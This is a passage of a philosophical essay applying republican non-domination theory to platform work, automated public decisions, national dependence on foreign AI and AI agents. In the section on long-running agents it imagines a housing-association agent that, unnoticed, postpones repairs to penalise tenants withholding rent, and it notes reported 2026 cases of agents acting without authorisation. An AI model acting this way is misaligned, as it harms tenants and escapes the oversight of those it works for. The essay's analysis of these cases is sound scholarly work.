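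Passengers also have some power over drivers, because drivers can lose their accounts over low ratings. Drivers interviewed by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2015) said they feared losing their jobs if their average rating fell below 4.7 out of 5. A passenger can mark a driver down because of heavy traffic, or because she dislikes his accent, and he has little chance of contesting the rating. Algorithms have deleted some workers' accounts without warning or any right to challenge the decision.

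Muldoon and Raekstad hold that owners and managers, acting together for the company, are the ones who dominate these workers. They would say the same if the software needed no human help, because owners and managers chose to install it and choose to keep it running. That seems right as long as the owners and managers can still switch it off.

Managers had these powers before apps, but a human supervisor can watch only a few people at once and will sometimes make an exception. Software can adjust the pay of thousands of couriers at the same time, and a courier who complains may get only an automatic reply. This is why Muldoon and Raekstad think such workers are more dominated than many ordinary employees. Van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, says the prevailing view among researchers in the field is that these systems give platforms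 excessive power.

In the studies by other researchers that Muldoon and Raekstad draw on, workers also said they liked choosing when to log on. This freedom is real, but the company can limit it by changing pay to get people to work when it needs them. Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that Taylor and Pettit are more hopeful about what competitive markets or a basic income could do for workers. A student who delivers meals for three apps and has other income does seem much freer than a driver who has borrowed money for a car and works for only one app.

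### What platform workers earn and what they can demand

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), an appeal to European governments, cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. French public research institutes and the medical charity Médecins du Monde published the survey in March 2026. On average, the workers worked 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. In Human Rights Watch's own research, which covered the United States and a dozen other countries, workers said they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Some said that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs.

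Losing an account is a serious threat to these couriers, because someone who works 63 hours for €252 is unlikely to have the savings to live on while looking for another job. Low pay is not itself domination, however, and the figures don't compare the couriers with similar workers under a human dispatcher, so they don't show how much of the hardship the software causes.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the main attempt to give such workers enforceable rights. It requires platforms to tell workers which data and main parameters their automated systems use and how much weight each parameter has. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for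 an explanation of other automated decisions and speak to a contact person who has the authority to discuss them.

These rules on automated management also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union. Workers can take their ratings and reviews to another company, which should make it easier for them to leave.

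According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can also get human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions. If the company reviews its own decision, republicans would still want to know who can overrule the company. An explanation from the platform's staff may help a courier correct a misunderstanding, but it doesn't protect her if the company understands the facts and wants to remove her anyway. In that case she needs a court or tribunal that can restore her account.

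Few of the about 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU can rely on these rights yet. A directive places duties on governments, so a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company until her own country has passed the necessary law. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to do this, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Several others, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had implemented parts of the directive. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

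### The case for taking decisions away from officials

The directive requires that a human decide whether to close a worker's account, on the assumption that this is safer for the worker. In *Rule by Automation*, by contrast, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that republicans should want automated systems to replace the discretion of government officials, for the same reason that they want laws to replace the discretion of kings.

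Someone has to decide whether a law covers a case and what follows if it does, and a vague law leaves that person a lot of discretion. Pettit accepts this discretion provided that people can contest decisions, abuses can be punished, the officials are trusted by local standards, citizens have equal influence over the law, and the law rests on reasons that everyone can accept.

Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. In their example, the law lets police officers search anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Members of the public had an equal say in adopting this standard, and anyone can challenge a search in court. But because the standard is vague, judges will often defer to the officer, so a person in the street still depends to some extent on what the officer decides. Pettit could say that we need somebody to enforce the law, so we have to accept some discretion. Sparks and Jayaram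 reply that we no longer have to accept it if a machine can enforce the law.

Some people think automation reduces domination, for three reasons. On Pettit's view only agents can dominate, and they assume that automated systems aren't agents. An automated system also applies its rules the same way every time, which makes its decisions easier to predict. And because it has no moods, claimants have no reason to flatter it, as they might flatter a caseworker who controls their benefits.

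An obvious objection is that the system carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram cite Lovett's defence of known rules and answer that even this would be an improvement, because a general decision made in advance leaves less room for picking on individuals. But they accept that many republicans want more than this, so they set out three conditions under which a system would not simply transmit its makers' will:

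- The people's representatives, or bodies to which they have delegated authority, adopt the system.
- Citizens can contest its decisions.
- It gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept as relevant.

A bank's loan algorithm can fail all three. Customers don't elect the bank's managers, they may have no way to appeal, and the bank can choose whatever factors make it the most money. Even if the algorithm works consistently, it then just encodes the bankers' interests. The same model might pass if parliament decided which factors lenders may consider and rejected applicants could appeal to an independent body. So the argument doesn't help a delivery platform that says its software treats every courier alike, because the company alone decides what the software rewards.

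The second condition creates a difficulty, because a claimant who appeals to a human judge is again subject to human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals as well, but say that automating only the first decision would still help, because a wrong decision can do damage before it is reversed.

One worry is that a machine can't show mercy, whereas a caseworker might overlook a form that arrived a day late because the claimant had been in hospital. A republican can reply that a claimant who depends on mercy has every reason to be humble, like the slave of a kind master. She would be more secure if the law gave her a right to extra time when she is ill, and a machine could apply that law too. But legislators can't foresee every hardship, and a system that allows no exceptions will treat people badly when their hardship is one the law doesn't cover.

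Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about a machine sending someone to prison, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They suggest this is because we can blame or resent a human judge, who is open to our judgement as we are to hers. We can criticise a machine, but there is no point in resenting it, and its designers can often say they didn't foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how important this is, but it seems to matter more for a prison sentence than for a parking fine.

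### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A scandal in the Netherlands is a good test of both arguments, because it involved a risk model, human officials and a strict rule. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. According to Maas, biased training data made the authority's system more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as a fraud risk. Officials wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud and demanded that they repay the allowance. A parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. Maas simplifies her argument by imagining that the system allocated benefits by itself, but she says in a note that the real one only assisted officials.

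An official who sees a warning from such a system can easily mistake it for evidence of guilt. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags only 5% of the honest ones:

- Fraudulent claims flagged: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- Honest claims flagged: 5% of 99,000 = 4,950

In this invented example, about 86% of the 5,750 people flagged are honest. So a flag should at most prompt someone to look at the file, and a flagged person needs a real chance to answer. If the model also flags foreigners more often, more of the honest people it flags will be foreigners.

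The system clearly failed one of Sparks and Jayaram's conditions, because nationality is not a reason that everyone could accept for suspecting a parent of fraud. It also did badly on the other two. Parliament had passed the law on benefits, but that isn't the same as approving the criteria a risk model uses. Parents could go to court, but they could hardly challenge a risk score they didn't know about. Sparks and Jayaram could add that officials' discretion caused some of the harm, since officials decided how to treat the people the model had flagged.

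The repayment rule is harder for them to explain. Under the authority's all-or-nothing approach, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to return the whole allowance. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. A machine could have applied the rule without prejudice or bad temper and still ruined families over small mistakes. These parents needed someone with the authority to say that the demand was disproportionate. Taking discretion away from officials would have left the rule in place and made its enforcement more efficient.

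Sparks and Jayaram's conditions can deal with this only if we read them strictly. A right to appeal has to include the chance of winning when the rule itself is unreasonable. Access to a court that only checks whether officials followed the rule is not enough.

Maas's argument is stronger on accountability, since parents depended on the authority for money they needed to work, and for years they couldn't make it answer for what it did. But the state held most of the power, so this was public domination, and the model's developers mattered much less. Her explanation of the cause also fits only part of what happened. The risk model may be a case of technology developing faster than the law, but the all-or-nothing approach came from how officials and judges read an existing law.

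She also asks whether the system would have dominated a Dutch-born citizen like her if it had judged her. If AI only made existing domination worse, the answer would be no. On Pettit's view, a Dutch-born parent who received the allowance was also in the authority's power, because it could have demanded the whole allowance back over a missing receipt. She was luckier than an immigrant parent because the authority was less likely to suspect her, but she had no more control over what it did.

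### When the system learns

Sparks and Jayaram's examples include machine learning systems that detect tax evasion and algorithms that help decide on bail, but their argument works best for something like a red-light camera, which applies a rule that legislators wrote and drivers know. Nobody writes the rule that a learning system follows. Developers give it examples of past decisions or outcomes, and it adjusts its parameters until its results fit them. If officials used to suspect foreigners more often, the system may learn to flag them more often too, even though nobody programmed it to.

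Such a system can still be consistent, because the same version can give the same score to two identical claims. But its decisions are harder to predict. A driver knows she must stop at a red light, but a claimant may not know which of a hundred details about her life raised her score, or whether the same details will count next year after the agency retrains the model. She can't plan around a rule she can't find out, so she loses much of the benefit that Lovett saw in public rules.

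Officials still have discretion. They choose the training examples, set the score that triggers an investigation, and decide when to retrain the model. In the invented agency, a manager could lower the threshold so that the model flagged 10% of honest claims instead of 5%, and that one change would put another 4,950 honest people under suspicion. A manager of human caseworkers would have to persuade all of them to become more suspicious, and some might refuse or complain. Automation can protect a claimant from a caseworker who dislikes her while leaving everyone more exposed to the few people who control the settings.

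A language model that reads appeal letters is further from a fixed rule. An agency could use it to judge whether a parent had a reasonable excuse for a missing receipt. "Reasonable excuse" is the kind of vague standard that worried Sparks and Jayaram in the case of police officers. The model has to interpret the standard, and its answer may depend on how the letter is written. If polite or well-educated people got better results, claimants would again have a reason to work on their tone, even though there was no official to please.

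A model like this might have helped some of the Dutch parents by recognising hardships that the rule ignored. But the more it can do that, the less its decisions resemble the application of a rule, and the more claimants need an independent tribunal that can overturn them. In a note, Sparks and Jayaram exclude highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will from their discussion. If a system had one, they could no longer assume it was incapable of dominating anyone, and replacing an official with it might only put claimants at the discretion of a different decision-maker.

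## Countries that depend on AI controlled abroad

A government can protect people from a bank's model or a delivery company's app only if it can make and enforce laws. It may hesitate to regulate a foreign AI company if the company or its home government could cut off services that local hospitals and tax offices need. Republican theorists therefore think that whole countries can be dominated, and that this makes their residents less free.

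### Free states and free citizens

In his 2010 article "A Republican Law of Peoples", Pettit extends non-domination to relations between states. He wants each state to represent its people and be effective enough to serve them, without being dominated by outsiders. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he counts other states, international agencies and multinational corporations among the outsiders that might dominate a people.

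Domination of a state matters to its citizens because they rely on the state to protect them and are supposed to share control over it. If an outsider can decide what the state does, the citizens' share of control is worth less. In June 2025, for example, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries with digital taxes or regulations. Breaking off talks about a better deal may only withdraw an offer, but blocking chips that a country already buys would remove an option it already has.

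*What is a Free State?* (Ronzoni and Laborde, 2016) argues that globalisation gives states and companies new ways to dominate other states, which exposes the citizens of those states to domination too. *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni, 2024) adds that a country may be formally independent and hold regular elections while outsiders in effect make its most important decisions. The outsiders may not even have to threaten it, since a government that fears a corporation will move its factories elsewhere may weaken its labour laws before the corporation asks.

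*Free states for free citizens!?* describes republicans as divided over the remedy. Some want to move decisions to global bodies, perhaps even a world federation, while Laborde and Ronzoni want international institutions that states control. Ronzoni argues that citizens can more easily keep watch over a government that is close to them.

All this assumes that the state represents its people. Pettit thinks that only a representative state can validly complain of domination by outsiders. On his view, if a foreign company can switch off the AI that a dictator's ministries use, it takes no control away from the dictator's subjects, because they had none. Gädeke disagrees, as she did about the mugger. In *The Domination of States*, she argues that anyone who dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how they will be governed. If the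 dictator fell, for example, the company could still switch off the ministries' AI, and could use that power to influence what kind of government replaced him.

### Who can cut a country off

A hospital in Porto that uses a hosted American model to summarise patients' notes depends on a long chain of suppliers. The table lists who could interrupt the service.

| What the hospital needs | Companies that could withhold it | Governments that could order them to | How soon the hospital would suffer |
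|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia, which designs most of them, and TSMC, which makes them | Mainly the United States, but also Taiwan | Slowly, because installed chips keep working |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft or Google | The United States | At once |
| Access to the model | The provider | The United States | At once |
| New versions of the model | Its developer | The United States | Gradually, as the old version falls behind |

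If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would no longer need the second and third links, and losing the others would harm it only over time.

With the hosted model, a patient in Porto is exposed to two powers. The provider could withdraw the model for commercial reasons, or the American government could order it to. The patient has no vote on the provider's board or in American elections. She can vote for a Portuguese government, and through it has some influence over European Union rules that the provider must follow in Europe. The EU can fine a provider that breaks those rules, but it can't make the provider keep selling there or cancel an American order.

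Using several providers helps with only one of these powers. Suppose each American provider has an independent 5% chance of cutting the hospital off in a given year, and there is a 1% chance that the American government orders all of them to do so. The hospital's chance of losing access entirely is then:

- With one provider: 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = about 6%
- With two providers: 1 − (0.9975 × 0.99) = about 1.2%

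However many American providers it adds, the chance can't fall below 1%, and nobody in Portugal controls whether that order comes.

### Chips, models and a prosecutor's email

The United States has changed its rules on chip exports several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and Russia could buy practically none, and most other countries faced limits. The rule would also have restricted exports of the parameters of the most capable closed models. It put ten EU countries, including Germany, in the first group and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the second, although all belong to a single market. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Portugal's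 voters had no say in either the limits or their withdrawal.

China's access changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. The United States may have had good security reasons for restricting these chips, though it is harder to see how a share of the revenue improves security. Its power over China's access would be unchecked even if all its reasons were good.

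Companies also restrict who may use their models even when no government requires it. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other places it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026, after briefing senior American officials, it announced that it would release its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. A country that wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own power grid therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to give it access.

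The case Europeans mention most often involves email rather than AI. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged a process that ended in Khan's disconnection. It is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft made the decision or the court did so under pressure. Either way, Khan lost a basic work tool after a foreign government sanctioned him. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

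Governments now discuss such risks as matters of digital sovereignty. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, EU governments signed a declaration saying they wanted Europe to be able to act autonomously and choose its own digital technology, while still working with partners abroad. The goal is a choice of suppliers rather than self-sufficiency, which is close to the republican ideal. But the declaration isn't binding, and it didn't by itself make leaving an American provider cheaper.

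### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state can also depend on a firm. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created because adversaries might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using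 its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. One of his officials warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. If Anthropic could have done either at will, republican theorists would have had reason to worry about a private company dominating a democratic state.

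The evidence showed that once Anthropic had delivered a model for use on military systems, it could not see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before approving it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The department could also change suppliers. Hegseth said that it had many others, and he allowed six months for the change.

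Anthropic did keep some power over future models, because it decides how to train them and whether to offer them. This mattered to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the government in September in a parallel case under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said that the label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". A republican would agree that good intentions are not a safeguard, but that doesn't show that this label was the right response.

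The government had much more power over Anthropic than Anthropic had over the government. It could take away the company's federal customers and frighten off many private ones, though the company could at least challenge this in court. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. The appeals court has been more deferential to the government. In an earlier order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a conflict.

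In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

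The government's supporters have a reasonable point about democracy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California court paid too little attention to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Republican theorists of freedom also want elected governments, not companies, to decide how a country fights. But if only a company's terms of use protect Americans from mass surveillance, their privacy depends on the company's goodwill, and they need a law that binds the government because the company may change its terms.

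The terms gave people outside the United States even less protection. One of the two restrictions protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and Anthropic's policy for the military expressly allowed foreign intelligence analysis. The patient in Porto had no vote over the government that wanted fewer restrictions and no say in the terms the company was defending.

A foreign health ministry that used a hosted model would also be in a weaker position than the Pentagon. The provider could switch the model off, and the ministry could not invoke American emergency laws or scare away the provider's other customers.

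### When dependence is mutual

One objection is that all countries depend on one another for food, fuel and medicine, and few people call this domination. Suppliers need customers, so they have a reason not to abuse that dependence. If the United States cut off Portuguese hospitals from its AI, governments everywhere would look for other suppliers, and American companies would lose business. Pettit also doesn't ask countries to be self-sufficient.

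The objection works best between powers of similar strength. In October 2025 China announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, each government suspended some of its new restrictions for a year. Each side had shown that it could hurt the other, and both held back. But like Schmidt's two gunslingers, both kept the power to do harm. European manufacturers needed the same minerals and were not represented at the meeting.

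Small countries usually can't retaliate like this. Suppose a country pays American providers €300 million a year and would lose €6 billion while replacing them in a hurry. If the providers earn €60 billion a year in total, cutting the country off would cost them 0.5% of their revenue. The country would lose 20 times as much as the providers, who could easily bear their loss. If 27 countries could threaten to leave together, the providers would have far more to lose, provided that each country believed the others would keep their word.

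The ability to leave may matter more than an equal balance of losses. *Beyond consent and coercion* (2013) compares two unequal Cold War relationships, the Soviet Union's with Central and Eastern Europe and the United States' with Western Europe. It argues that an unequal relationship avoids domination if the stronger state uses its power only for goals both have agreed on, and the weaker state can end the arrangement peacefully on its own. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and American troops left the country. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union used tanks to overthrow its government.

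By this standard, a country can rely heavily on foreign AI without being dominated if it can switch suppliers within the notice period at a cost it can bear. Few governments could do this today if their offices ran on one hosted model, though many could probably do it for translation or drafting letters.

Varda and Anđelković (2024), in *The Great Invigilator*, think even a country's consent is not enough, because global economic processes can constrain the country unjustly if they violate its self-government. They are right that a government may sign a contract because it sees no alternative. But on Pettit's view a global process, like a storm, doesn't itself dominate a country, though it may leave the country in the power of a company or government.

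### Whether a national model makes people free

Some governments have responded by paying for their own models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer with Nvidia chips. No foreign company can withdraw it, but Switzerland still needs foreign chips to train a successor. Apertus is also less capable than the best American models, so switching to it would mean worse answers for many purposes.

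A national model also gives the government power over the people who use it. If a ministry hosts the only model that schools and courts may use, the ministry can read what people ask and slant the answers. In a democracy with independent courts this may still be an improvement, because citizens have some control over the ministry and none over a foreign president. In a dictatorship it would probably make things worse. People may be able to learn about a massacre their government denies only from a foreign chatbot, and a national model would give the government a reason to block that chatbot. Gädeke could object to foreign control over such a country without wanting the dictator to have that control instead.

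If a domestic company owns the national model, the country's parliament can at least regulate it without another government's permission. An open-weight release also makes users less dependent on their own government. A hospital in Geneva, for example, could keep using its copy of Apertus after a new Swiss government stopped supporting the project, as long as it had computers to run it.

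## Whether AI can dominate when no human controls it

The patient in Porto depends on an American company and an American president. She can do little about either, but both are agents who could decide to cut off her hospital. Republican theory is built for cases like this. Lovett writes, in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "to be dominated is to have a master". A storm can't be anyone's master, and Lovett and Pettit would say the same of a market. If an AI system came to run people's lives after every human had lost control of it, it isn't obvious whether the AI would be their master or something more like a storm.

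Whether AI can dominate depends largely on its role. It may be a human master's instrument or an agent in its own right. Or there may be many systems that react to one another and together produce an effect nobody planned.

### Instruments and overseers

Suppose a housing association uses software to decide whose repairs come first. If its managers can move a tenant to the bottom of the list whenever they like, they dominate her in the ordinary way, and the software is their instrument. Muldoon and Raekstad say much the same about the owners and managers of delivery apps.

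An AI system could dominate people without completely escaping human control. A plantation owner could dismiss the overseer, but the overseer could still whip the slaves whenever the owner was away, so the slaves had to fear both. If an AI system can be an agent at all, it could be in the overseer's position, with plenty of leeway over tenants while the managers kept the formal power to stop it.

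That formal power may also be worth little, because the managers have less real control the more harm they would cause by using it. Say the association has handed its rent accounts, door codes and repair contracts to an AI system and dismissed the staff who managed them. The managers can still turn the system off, but if that would leave 3,000 households without working locks or heating repairs for a month, they may put up with a great deal from the system before doing so.

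### What counts as an agent

Pettit defines agency fairly broadly. A system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. It needn't always succeed. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, feelings or a biological body, and it covers companies and states as well as people. *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by Pettit and Christian List, uses a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright as a simple example of an agent. So he has no objection in principle to calling a machine an agent.

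This definition distinguishes a burglar from a flood. If a tenant piles sandbags against her door, water may still get in, but not by changing course in order to get around them. A burglar who finds the door blocked will try the window. He keeps the same goal and changes his method, so precautions are less effective against him. He may also respond to what the tenant says or offers, which gives her a reason to placate him that she doesn't have with a flood.

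Pettit distinguishes plan-making agents, which can work out what to do in a more or less open range of circumstances, from plan-taking agents, which can only follow ready plans for a limited number of situations. The distinction applies to individuals as well as groups. Among groups, a local council is plan-making and its lifesavers are plan-taking. In earlier work Pettit thought that only plan-making agents had a will, but he now sets that restriction aside and allows that a plan-taking group can dominate. The lifesavers would dominate beachgoers if, for example, they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

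The old restriction still makes some sense for machines. The lifesavers are people and could turn a swimmer away because they disliked her. A machine that only matches situations to preset responses has no such discretion. If it bars everyone under 1.4 metres from the water, a short swimmer depends on whoever chose that height and can change it. She hardly depends on the machine's will, even if we call the machine an agent.

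### A scoring rule, a chatbot and a long-running agent

The housing association could use AI in several ways. It might start with a fixed scoring rule for empty flats, which gives an applicant 10 points for each child, 20 for a disability and one for each month on the waiting list. A disabled woman with two children who has waited 15 months then has

(2 × 10) + 20 + 15 = 55 points

and the next flat goes to whoever has most. The rule may settle where she lives for the next twenty years, but it isn't an agent. It has no goal that it would pursue by another route if the first one failed. If a clerk enters one child instead of two, nothing in the rule will detect the mistake or make up for it. It also fails Pettit's knowledge condition, because it contains no representation of its own power. If anyone dominates her, it is the people who can rewrite the points.

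The association might also offer a chatbot that answers tenants' questions, including ones nobody anticipated, so it would do more than pick from a list of plans. Suppose a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent until someone fixes her boiler. A false answer could misrepresent her options, though an honest mistake wouldn't count as interference. To have a power of interference in Pettit's sense, the chatbot would also have to represent, in some form, that she relies on it and that it could mislead her. A capable model may do this during a conversation. But a chatbot without memory or tools does nothing between her questions, and she can check its answer with a neighbour or a lawyer. The association has much more power over her, because it can change the chatbot's instructions for every tenant at once.

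A long-running agent, by contrast, is an AI system that works on a task for days or months with little supervision, using tools such as email and payment accounts. The association tells it to keep rent arrears below 2%. When a tenant falls behind, the agent can offer her a payment plan, send warnings, postpone a repair or prepare an eviction, and if one method fails it tries another. It therefore looks like a plan-making agent by Pettit's definition. It also keeps a record of its tools and their effects on tenants, so it meets the knowledge condition, at least in a functional sense.

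Suppose the agent detects that tenants pay sooner when their repairs are late, and starts postponing repairs for anyone who withholds rent in protest. Nobody at the association notices. The agent has attached a penalty to an option the tenants had before, it can do this to any of them, and no one checks it. Pettit's theory seems to imply that the agent dominates the tenants, even in months when all repairs happen on time.

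The knowledge condition has the same awkward result here as it had for the employer who didn't know the law. If the door codes are in a file the agent has never opened, the agent gains the power to lock tenants out only when it reads that file. Engineers could log what an agent has read, which nobody can do for a human manager, but the log wouldn't show everything the agent could infer.

In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Such an agent doesn't necessarily dominate anybody, but these cases make it harder to treat every agent as the obedient instrument of the person who gave it a task.

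### Grading agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung grades AI systems on five dimensions instead of asking only whether they are agents. The table applies his criteria to the association's systems.

| Dimension | Fixed scoring rule | Chatbot that only writes text | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: it seeks out certain results | None | Some | High, if it compares the likely results of different actions |
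| Autonomy: it starts activity itself and learns | None | Little, because it waits for a prompt | Considerable |
| Efficacy: it affects the world without human help | None | None | Considerable, less if a human supervises it |
| Planning: it links decisions over time | None | Little, if it keeps nothing between conversations | Considerable |
| Intentionality: it acts for reasons it can reflect on | None | Doubtful | Uncertain |

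Dung treats goal-directedness as the basis of the other dimensions. He says a system has a goal when describing it that way helps us predict or understand what it does. For example, we can sometimes understand a chess program better by saying that it aims to capture the queen. Describing a pocket calculator this way doesn't help, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. The scoring rule is like the calculator, so it rates zero on every dimension, even if its result automatically triggers a letter offering someone a flat.

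Dung's remarks on chatbots concern early ones that produced only text. A chatbot that can search the web and operate other software is closer to a long-running agent. He also doesn't think we can always add the dimensions up, since one system may plan further ahead while another needs less human help. This fits the question of domination, because some dimensions matter more to it than others.

Efficacy, for example, isn't quite the same as power. Dung accepts that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has less agency because they can do so little without other people. But a king in that condition could still have his subjects imprisoned if his guards obeyed his eye movements. Similarly, a chatbot that only writes recommendations could determine what happens to tenants if officials approved everything it wrote. The officials would share that power,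 since they could start reading the recommendations critically at any time.

### Whether it has a will

Sparks and Jayaram base much of their case for automation on the claim that automated systems "have neither wills nor intentions". They allowed an exception for highly advanced AI, which seemed remote to them in 2022. That exception is less remote now that an AI agent can spend weeks finding ways round obstacles.

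They could reply that a will takes more than finding ways round obstacles. Perhaps it requires consciousness, or at least the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them, which Dung calls full intentionality. Dung assumes, controversially, that a system could do this without being conscious, though he says it is an open question whether one really could.

Whether an AI agent has an inner life seems to matter little to a tenant. Suppose a human rent officer used to postpone the repairs of people who annoyed him, and the association replaces him with an AI agent that has the same tools and has learned to do the same thing. The tenant has as much reason to stay on the agent's right side as she had to stay on the officer's. Republicans asked what the officer could do and what could stop him, not how he felt about his power, and we can ask the same questions about the agent without first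 settling whether it has an inner life.

Replacing a human master with an AI may remove part of the insult of having a master, since there is no point in resenting a machine. The insecurity remains, and republicans object to that more than to the insult.

A better objection is that the agent only carries out the association's will, because the association gave it its goal. But an overseer also works towards the owner's goal, and still decides whom to whip. Dung links a high degree of autonomy to learning, including the ability to acquire goals that the designer didn't intend. By that standard, an agent that invents a penalty nobody asked for is less of an instrument than one that sends the reminders its managers wrote. It would be even less of an instrument if it kept collecting rent after the association went bankrupt.

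### Kolodny and the people behind the machine

On Kolodny's theory, by contrast, even a very powerful AI agent couldn't be anyone's superior, because only a natural person can be a superior. Sparks and Jayaram draw on his work to compare automated systems with dead legislators, whose laws we still follow though we have no ongoing social relations with them.

So if a tenant complains that the agent has made her an inferior, her complaint must be about the humans behind it. The managers may have exempted themselves from its penalties, or be pleased that tenants have become meek. If the agent treated her properly and no human gained a higher rank from it, Kolodny would not object to its power to evict her, just as he would not object to Birch's power over the translation bureau.

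This may oversimplify how people respond to machines. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. A tenant might well feel fear and gratitude, which he counts as submission, towards an agent that writes to her by name every week. Kolodny could reply that she has mistaken what the agent is, like someone who curtsies to a statue. That reply is convincing for a scoring rule, but less so for a system that remembers her, answers her and changes how it treats her depending on how she behaves.

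### Harm that nobody planned

Sometimes no single system is in a position to decide anything. Suppose ten landlords in a town each use their own software to screen applicants by credit score. None wants to be left with the people whom the others reject, so each program sets its minimum score two points above the previous month's average for the town. If they all begin at 600, the minimum after *n* months is

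600 + 2*n*

A woman with a score of 640 qualifies for a flat anywhere during the first 20 months. In the 21st month the minimum score reaches 642 and she no longer qualifies for one anywhere, though nothing about her has changed. No landlord chose that minimum, and some may not know what it is.

The ten programs aren't a group agent, because they have no shared goal or plan. If ten long-running agents exchanged messages and agreed to turn away anyone who had sued a landlord, they might well become one, and Pettit's theory would apply again. As things stand, the theory implies that the rising minimum hinders her without dominating her. Each landlord may still have some power over her, but none controls the town's minimum.

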